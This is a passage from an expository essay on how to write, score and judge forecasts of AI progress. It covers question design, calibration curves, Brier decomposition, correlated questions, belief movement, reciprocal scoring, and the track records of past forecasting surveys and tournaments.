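None of these scores is final before December 31. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the figure would rise from 27 hours on November 20 to about 35 by then, still within her range, but only if METR tested a new AI model and published the result in time. The interval score also depends on the units. An outcome of 100 hours would score 325 when measured in hours, which is 13 times the score for an outcome inside the range. Measured in doublings, it would score less than six times as much as an outcome inside the range. Both versions are proper, but forecasters should choose one before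 they know the outcome.

### Writing a question that can be scored

Cotra noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that these would somewhat change what it was measuring. She did not specify how to handle the change. A question about the earlier May 2027 example could settle such points in advance:

*Will METR publish, by June 30, 2027, a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for an AI model released to the public by May 31, 2027?*

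- The figure is METR's central estimate, using the automatically scored tasks and the method from its update of November 20, 2026.
- If METR replaces those tasks, its new main estimate counts. If METR publishes no usable estimate because AI models have become too capable for its tasks, a named panel decides whether the best one has passed 167 hours.
- Corrections count if METR publishes them by June 30.
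- One named person who has made no forecast on the question settles any other dispute.

A forecast question that specifies only "METR's time horizon" would be too vague. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35%. In March, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which could have changed the answer from yes to no for a question with a threshold near the published figure. The question also needs to specify the type of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also tested judgment. For example, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

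The rule for replacing a benchmark matters most when progress is fast, because that is when benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best AI models score too high for their scores to distinguish them. Canceling the question would then remove many of the cases in which forecasts of slow progress were wrong. Suppose an event has a 21% chance, and in half the cases where it happens, the organizers cancel the question because the benchmark has saturated. Among the questions that still count, the event happens 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.79), or about 12%, of the time, so forecasters would get the best expected score by stating 12%. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a similar problem with prizes. If AI brings unimaginable wealth, a reward for having predicted it is worth less, which gives people a reason to predict that it won't.

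The question has two dates because testing takes time. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR did not add the model to its results until February 2026. With a single deadline, a forecaster would have to predict METR's schedule as well as AI progress.

Judges should work from the original publication. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a description of the November results as tasks that take a person about a work week. A judge who read that as 40 hours would put the outcome at the top of Cotra's range, although METR's figure was 27 hours.

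Broader terms are harder to define. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", according to *Hurdles of using forecasting*. The essay defines a "leading lab" as one that, in the last two years, has carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This definition is precise, but applying it depends on someone continuing to publish data on training runs. Asking several overlapping questions makes the result less dependent on any one definition, but takes more work.

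A forecasting question about a breakthrough must define "breakthrough" without relying on the capability metric. One option is a training method that no leading developer had used in a released AI model before December 2026, and that cuts the computing power needed for a fixed result by at least a factor of three in controlled experiments. A forecaster could then give a 75% chance of 4 doublings if such a method arrives by the middle of the year and a 9% chance if there is no breakthrough, as in the first simulation. If the judge instead inferred breakthroughs from fast growth, even accurate conditional forecasts would look wrong.

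## Judging calibration over many forecasts and over time

A long series of outcomes can show whether events that a forecaster puts at 9% happen about 9% of the time, if the series contains enough independent evidence. One outcome isn't enough to show whether 9% or 21% was the better forecast in the worked example.

### The calibration curve and Murphy's decomposition

To draw a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, a judge groups past forecasts by stated probability, then plots the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points above it mean events happened more often than the forecaster expected. The table gives an invented record of 100 forecasts that AI would pass various thresholds.

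| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 40% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.003 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **50%** | **0.010** | **0.084** |

All three points lie above the diagonal, so this forecaster expected slower progress than there was. The last two columns come from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which splits the average Brier score into three parts:

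Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let pₖ be the probability stated in group k, qₖ the observed frequency, wₖ the group's share of all forecasts and ȳ the overall frequency. Then

reliability = Σ wₖ × (pₖ − qₖ)²
resolution = Σ wₖ × (qₖ − ȳ)²
uncertainty = ȳ × (1 − ȳ)

Within a group, the average Brier score is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ × (1 − qₖ), by the same algebra that proves the Brier score is proper. Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the average of the second term is uncertainty minus resolution.

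In the example, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.010 − 0.084 + 0.25 = 0.176. Despite its name, reliability measures error, so a lower value is better.

"Resolution" has two meanings in forecasting. A question's resolution is the decision about how it came out, while Murphy's resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) call Murphy's quantity "discrimination", which avoids the confusion.

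If the forecaster had stated 20%, 50% and 90% instead, reliability would have been zero and the score would have improved to 0.166. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, since reliability and discrimination would both have been zero. In this record, miscalibration therefore worsened the score much less than discrimination improved it.

Miscalibration can also outweigh discrimination. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an artificial example in which a forecaster faces six equally common kinds of event and states the true probability for five of them. For the sixth, which happens 55% of the time, the forecaster says 100%. That one mistake makes the reliability penalty (0.034) larger than the credit for discrimination (0.029), so the forecaster would have scored better by stating the overall average of 30% every time.

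Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across question sets because their uncertainty component depends only on the questions. If 10% of the events in a set happen, a score of 0.12 is worse than the 0.09 earned by always forecasting 10%. If half of the events happen, 0.12 is very good.

The shape of a calibration curve can also depend on how the judge groups the forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from summer 2016 using 9, 10 and 11 equally wide groups, and got three very different curves. Their method removes this choice by assuming that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and merging neighboring groups wherever the data show such a fall.

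Small samples also make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are, because chance alone moves observed frequencies away from stated probabilities. Siegert describes a correction for this effect. In the example, it implies that chance would add about 0.005 to reliability, half of the measured 0.010. With 20 forecasts instead of 100, chance would add about 0.025.

Sets of AI questions are often small. Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed 111 questions about AI progress that it had commissioned from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Dividing those 69 into ten groups would leave about seven questions in each.

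### One breakthrough, many questions

These calculations assume the questions are independent, but one breakthrough can change the answers to many AI questions at once. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 20 events, such as AI passing a certain score on each of 20 benchmarks this year. There is a 20% chance of a breakthrough that would raise each event's chance to 70%. Without the breakthrough, each event has a 20% chance. Each event's overall chance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

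Yet in one year out of five, about 14 of the 20 events will happen, and in each of the other years about 4 will. The chance of 14 or more is 12%, but a judge who treated the questions as independent would put it at about 1 in 4,000 and conclude that the forecaster was badly wrong.

If n outcomes each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

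For independent outcomes, the variance would be v/n. The correlated questions therefore measure the average as precisely as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation in the example is 0.19, so the 20 questions count as 4.3. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 20/10.5, or about 2. Adding questions would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, and even 100 questions would still count as about 2. (The 30 correlated benchmarks discussed earlier counted as four because the aim there was to estimate the spread of errors, and squared errors are less correlated than the errors themselves.)

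A forecaster who recalibrates after one surprising year can easily overcorrect. Suppose the forecaster's 30% was based on evidence equivalent to ten independent questions, and 14 of the 20 events then happen. Counting all 20 as independent would raise the next forecast to (3 + 14)/30, or 57%. Counting them as 4.3 independent events would raise it to (3 + 3)/14.3, or 42%, and even that is too high if the chance of a breakthrough hasn't changed. Treating the effective number of events as a simple count is only approximate, but the difference between the two forecasts is large.

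The same caution applies to long lists of recent misses. The forecasts Todd reviewed covered the same 18 months, so many of them missed for shared reasons. Errors in the same direction over several separate years would be stronger evidence than errors on another hundred questions about 2026. Tournament organizers can partly adjust for this, and Metaculus typically changes the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

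### Scoring a forecast that changes

People revise their forecasts, so a judge has to decide which versions to count. A spot score uses only the forecast standing at one fixed time. A time-averaged score weights each version by how long it stood.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. The example uses a rescaled log score, on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100.

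| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster did nothing on day 4, so the 70% from day 3 still counted. Time averaging rewards forecasting early and updating promptly, and Metaculus says it uses these scores to encourage updating. A spot score on day 5 would have been +68, with no penalty for the mistake on day 2.

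Averaging scores over time can go wrong when a question closes early, as many questions about AI milestones do. "Will AI pass this threshold by December?" can resolve yes in March but can't resolve no until the end of the year. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied a rule used by Good Judgment Open and other platforms that averaged the Brier score only over the time a question was open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it no longer can, but the question stays open for the rest of the year.

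A yes makes the first two weeks the forecaster's entire score. After a no, they count for only 2/52 of it. The expected score from stating p at the start is therefore

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p is 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. The platform can restore the incentive to be honest by dividing by the planned length of the question, so that each day has the same weight no matter when the question resolves. Metaculus does this by scoring the days after an early resolution as zero. The drawback is that someone who correctly forecasts an early yes gets a surprisingly small score.

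Sempere and Lawsen found other ways in which a fair score for one forecast can produce a misleading track record. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect a worse average after answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Track records are therefore comparable only if everyone answers the same questions. Prizes for the top few places also encourage forecasters to misstate their beliefs. In simulations of a five-question tournament with 30 other players, a perfect forecaster could raise their chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5% to 17.3% by misstating the spread of two forecasts. The gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller with about ten questions. An AI tournament may need many more than ten, because correlated questions provide fewer independent results.

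### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) developed a check for rational updating that uses a forecaster's revisions, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. The movement of a series of probabilities is the sum of the squared changes, and the uncertainty at probability p is p × (1 − p). If a forecaster updates rationally, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, so large changes of mind should usually leave the forecaster more certain.

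The result follows from the rule that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision. If the probability goes from p to p′, then

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Once a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement over the question's life equals the uncertainty at the start.

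Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of passing some threshold, then 35%, 60% and 90%, and then it passes.

| Change | Squared change |
|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 |
| 35% to 60% | 0.0625 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.0900 |
| 90% to yes | 0.0100 |
| **Total movement** | **0.185** |

The initial uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the forecast moved 16% more than expected. But one path proves very little. If the event had not happened after the forecast reached 90%, the last squared change would have been 0.81 and the total 0.985. The equality holds only on average across such paths.

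For a question that starts at 20%, Augenblick and Rabin can rule out rational updating at the 95% level from a single path if movement exceeds about 2.2, almost 14 times the initial uncertainty. That limit is conservative, but the path in the table, with movement of 0.185, is far below it. Too little movement on a single path can never count against a forecaster. For example, someone who expects a breakthrough at an unknown time should lower the probability slightly each month that nothing happens, and may reach zero with almost no movement. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for data with total movement of at least 3, which would take about 16 paths like the one in the table. The paths must also be independent, so 16 questions decided by one breakthrough would not be enough.

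In data from more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Excess movement suggests forecasters overreact to news or give too little weight to what they knew before, while too little movement suggests the opposite. Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction also works on questions that are still open, which is useful for distant AI milestones.

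A normal amount of total movement in a forecast can hide errors that offset each other. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone forecasting AI progress with both habits would revise too much after every minor product release and too little after a breakthrough. Measuring movement separately after major and minor news could reveal this.

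Repeated revision in one direction is a different warning sign. The forecaster in the example moved up every time. The same pattern across many questions would suggest a slow reaction to evidence or too much confidence in the original view. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests detect this pattern better than theirs does. The simplest is to average the revisions with their signs, since increases and decreases should cancel. With 25 independent revisions of about 10 percentage points each, the average should usually lie within 4 points of zero.

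The judge must include questions that resolved no and questions that are still open. A forecast that starts at 20% has to rise if the answer turns out to be yes, so forecasts of milestones that AI reached will drift upward even if they were perfectly calibrated. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times, in April, August and November 2026, but its forecasters were revising closely related dates in response to the same news, so their record is closer to one path than to many. Dates are also unsuitable for the movement test because, as Augenblick and Rabin show, a rational person's expected value for a quantity can follow any path if the possible outcomes range widely enough. The forecaster should instead record the probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date.

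### Claims that resolve late or never

Some of the most important claims about AI won't resolve for decades, and others never will. Forecasters can use short-term indicators in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them, on the grounds that several imperfect signals are better than one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked experts to build simple networks of questions about AI risk, to find near-term questions whose answers would be informative about the long-term question.

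The amount an indicator is expected to move a forecast is one measure of how informative it is. Suppose someone gives a long-term claim a 20% chance, and an indicator has a 30% chance of coming out yes. A yes would raise the claim's chance to 40%, and a no would lower it to 11%. The expected squared change is 0.017, about 11% of the initial uncertainty of 0.16. Most of the uncertainty would remain after either result.

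An indicator can test only forecasts of the indicator itself, so someone could predict time horizons perfectly and still be wrong about what they imply for the economy or for safety. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) says that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. An index of overlapping questions helps, but *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* warns that it can bore forecasters and does not fully capture the vaguest concepts.

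A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some condition is met. Judges can score it only if the condition is met, so if each condition has a 10% chance, 90% of the forecasts will go unscored on average. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead people about whether the condition causes the outcome.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI proves unusually dangerous. If it does, governments have an 80% chance of limiting AI training, and a limit cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%. If AI is less dangerous, they have a 10% chance of imposing a limit, and a limit cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 3%. The limit helps in both cases, but the correct conditional forecasts are a 14% chance of disaster with a limit and 6% without one, because governments mostly impose limits when the danger is high.

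Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) discuss the same problem in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of mask mandates and COVID-19 deaths. To address it, they ask forecasters what would happen if a policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. Nobody can observe the answer, so they divide people with strong track records into independent groups and score each person on how well they predict the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to estimate the truth.

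To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions that would resolve within a month, about things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which received a Brier score, reciprocal scoring against a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), or no accuracy score. On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group did as well as the Brier group, and both were more accurate than the unscored group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the Brier group did slightly better.

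The experiment supports the method for short-term questions about familiar quantities, but can't show that it works for distant ones. Reciprocal scoring is also weak on unforeseen breakthroughs, because a forecaster who has thought of a new training method, and expects the other group to have missed it, will score better by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But people who rely on the same trend models don't miss things independently, and a mistake they share would earn them all good scores. Reciprocal scoring is also vulnerable to lazy forecasters and to friends who coordinate across teams.

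AI systems may make some of these methods cheaper. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but three kinds of question remain hard or unproven:

- **Conditional questions.** About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best human forecasters.
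- **Causal questions.** An AI forecaster could combine many conditional forecasts to separate a policy's effect from the circumstances that led to it. Ten yes-or-no variables would require about a thousand branches, too many for people but affordable for AI. Nobody has yet measured how well this works. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the result.
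- **AI progress.** In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did.

The missed Millennium Prize forecast is weak evidence on its own. Alexander's stronger claim is that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though he reports that some experts don't agree there is a problem.

### Correcting forecasts from a track record

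Recalibration means correcting new forecasts using the errors in old ones. For the invented record of 100 forecasts, the most direct method is to replace a stated 10% with 20%, 40% with 50%, and 80% with 90%. With less data, a correction with only one adjustable number is safer because it is less likely to fit noise. For example, doubling the odds turns 10% into 18%, 40% into 57%, and 80% into 89%, which would cut the record's reliability term from 0.010 to about 0.002.

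Neither correction would improve discrimination, because forecasts in the same group would remain in the same group. For example, recalibrating won't help a forecaster tell which benchmarks AI will solve first.

A forecaster must apply the correction only to the kind of forecast it was estimated from. If the record consists of unadjusted trend-model outputs, the forecaster should double the odds on the worked example's 9%, which gives 17%. Doubling the odds on the 21% forecast, which already allows for trend breaks, would give 35% and count the same past surprises twice. A forecaster should therefore save the model output and the adjusted forecast separately each time.

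Corrections from other fields can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament, "extremized" its combined forecasts by pushing them away from 50%, for example from 70% to 85% or from 30% to 15%. The same correction would lower a 9% forecast to about 0.9%, whereas allowing for an unforeseen breakthrough would raise it. Sempere and Lawsen also show that time-averaged scores that mishandle early closing can reward extremizing when a proper score would penalize it. They estimate that the project might have gained 10% to 20% this way, less than its reported lead over other teams.

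An old correction can also mislead when conditions change. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most median forecasts were close to the outcome, so someone who recalibrated on that survey would have changed little before the surprises of 2026. A forecaster who now doubles the odds because of 2026 may overcorrect. If they have also replaced an old seven-month doubling time in their model with the current 3.6 months, the model already includes much of that correction.

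The subject of the questions can also change. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known AI forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI depended mainly on technical progress, which they predicted well by expecting straight lines on logarithmic charts to continue. Politics, economics and culture now matter more, and those methods work poorly for them. Even if doubling the odds is right for benchmark scores, the record that supports it is no reason to double the odds of a new law or a deliberate slowdown.

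Giving recent years more weight helps a correction adapt but bases it on less evidence. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, even an endless record provides only as much evidence as three equally weighted years. When one breakthrough can decide most of a year's questions, those three years amount to about three independent observations.

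## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The public record of scorable forecasts of AI progress goes back only to about 2016, and most of the outcomes date from 2022 or later. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress, but the size of the error depends on who they were, what they forecast and when.

### Early contests and surveys

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on the platform Hypermind in which superforecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks, MATH (problems from high-school mathematics competitions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects). The blog Planned Obsolescence reports the results.

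| Benchmark | Best score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. In mid-2022 he published his own forecasts for the following summer. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He seems to have learned from the earlier surprise, but two results from the same year can't show that he had become well calibrated.

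Surveys of AI researchers have a more mixed record. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Their answers were reasonably well calibrated. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language. A second survey in mid-2022 was less accurate. For example, the experts thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay, but it could do so a few months later.

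### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a summary by the institute and Bridget Williams. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

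| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, even though better language models contributed to all of them. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%. Both groups were badly surprised, though all four outcomes may reflect a single surprise.

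The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Speeding up all technology forecasts in response to the AI results would have made these errors worse.

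Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or another that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports starting from a trend in general, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the scores on MATH.

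### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI developments in 2025. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the 421 responses. Some benchmark scores jumped when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, so the table shows scores from before and after the announcement where both are available.

| Benchmark | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
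|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But the organizers added o3's scores to the survey several weeks after it opened, so people who answered later only had to predict a rise from 24% to 40% on FrontierMath. Extending a trend after a breakthrough is easier than predicting the breakthrough. The RE-Bench result is also less exact because it comes from one AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher.

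On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found two likely reasons. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. A better model of AI capability would not have fixed this second mistake, which was about what companies would report.

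The forecasters did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value, and the same growth from the December figure would have given $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting value therefore explains about half of the error, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

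The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three levels. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

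The AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost any other group, so their accurate medians don't show that forecasters in general did well. The medians also don't confirm the respondents' long-term views, because people who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them sooner. Similarly, the 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

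### The expert panel and Todd's forecasts

A broader group has expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts and those of others in October 2026.

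Todd's largest error on a benchmark was on FrontierMath. He forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected, and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast the 2025 score months before Todd made his lower forecast for 2026, so the choice of panel can matter more than how recent the forecast is.

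The panel's forecasts of coding ability also went out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five of the 15 problems in the set. Earlier AI models had together solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but with so few problems, solving two more could be enough to reach a score forecast for five years later.

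The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that in 8.4 months would mean doubling every 7.1 months, which is close to METR's original doubling time. Using METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the experts' year-end figure.

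The experts expected much slower growth after that. They gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Assuming mid-2030, this implies a doubling time of about 21 months. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies 11 months by the same calculation. Both forecasts therefore implied that growth would slow below its earlier trend.

Revenue forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counts $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high, though. Three of his formal forecasts were within his intervals, and two were far too low.

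Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says that milestones the company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. He also says that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. These conclusions rest on only a few independent results because the questions were so closely related. Todd also chose which public statements to include.

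### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. By Todd's account, their median answer was about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to do so by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

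These numbers are closer than they look. If AI has the same small chance of success each year, a median of 2054 implies a 7% chance by the end of 2027, the same as Todd's estimate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which implies a similar chance, about 9%, of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027. Many of the experts with low forecasts cited this rate. It would be a reasonable starting point if nothing had changed, but forecasters had to judge whether AI had changed it.

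On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

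A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed ten weeks later. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, produced a proof of 17 million lines in Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. The two proofs came from different companies, so the first was not an isolated success. But they aren't two fully independent failures of the forecasts, because anyone who underestimated AI's general ability in mathematics would have missed both.

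Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the rules of the prize. The institute can award the money only after a solution has been public for at least two years, and LEAP's respondents pointed out that this made an award by 2027 nearly impossible. Someone who took the question to be about the award could have given a low probability while expecting AI to solve a problem in 2026. Other forecasters argued that AI would need entirely new architectures or could not produce deep new ideas, and the proofs are much stronger evidence against their forecasts than against those based on the prize rules.

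Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. That is weak evidence of Schmidt's forecasting skill, because so many people make bold public predictions about AI that someone will have predicted any surprise.

### Forecasts of faster progress

Some forecasters were too cautious, but *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put the figure at 75%. A change that the scenario placed a year after its publication would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

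Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario also predicted $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's published curve, which contained an error.

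The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine these results. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which are less favorable to their scenario. The scenario greatly underestimated revenue for September 2026. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by then, while Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion.

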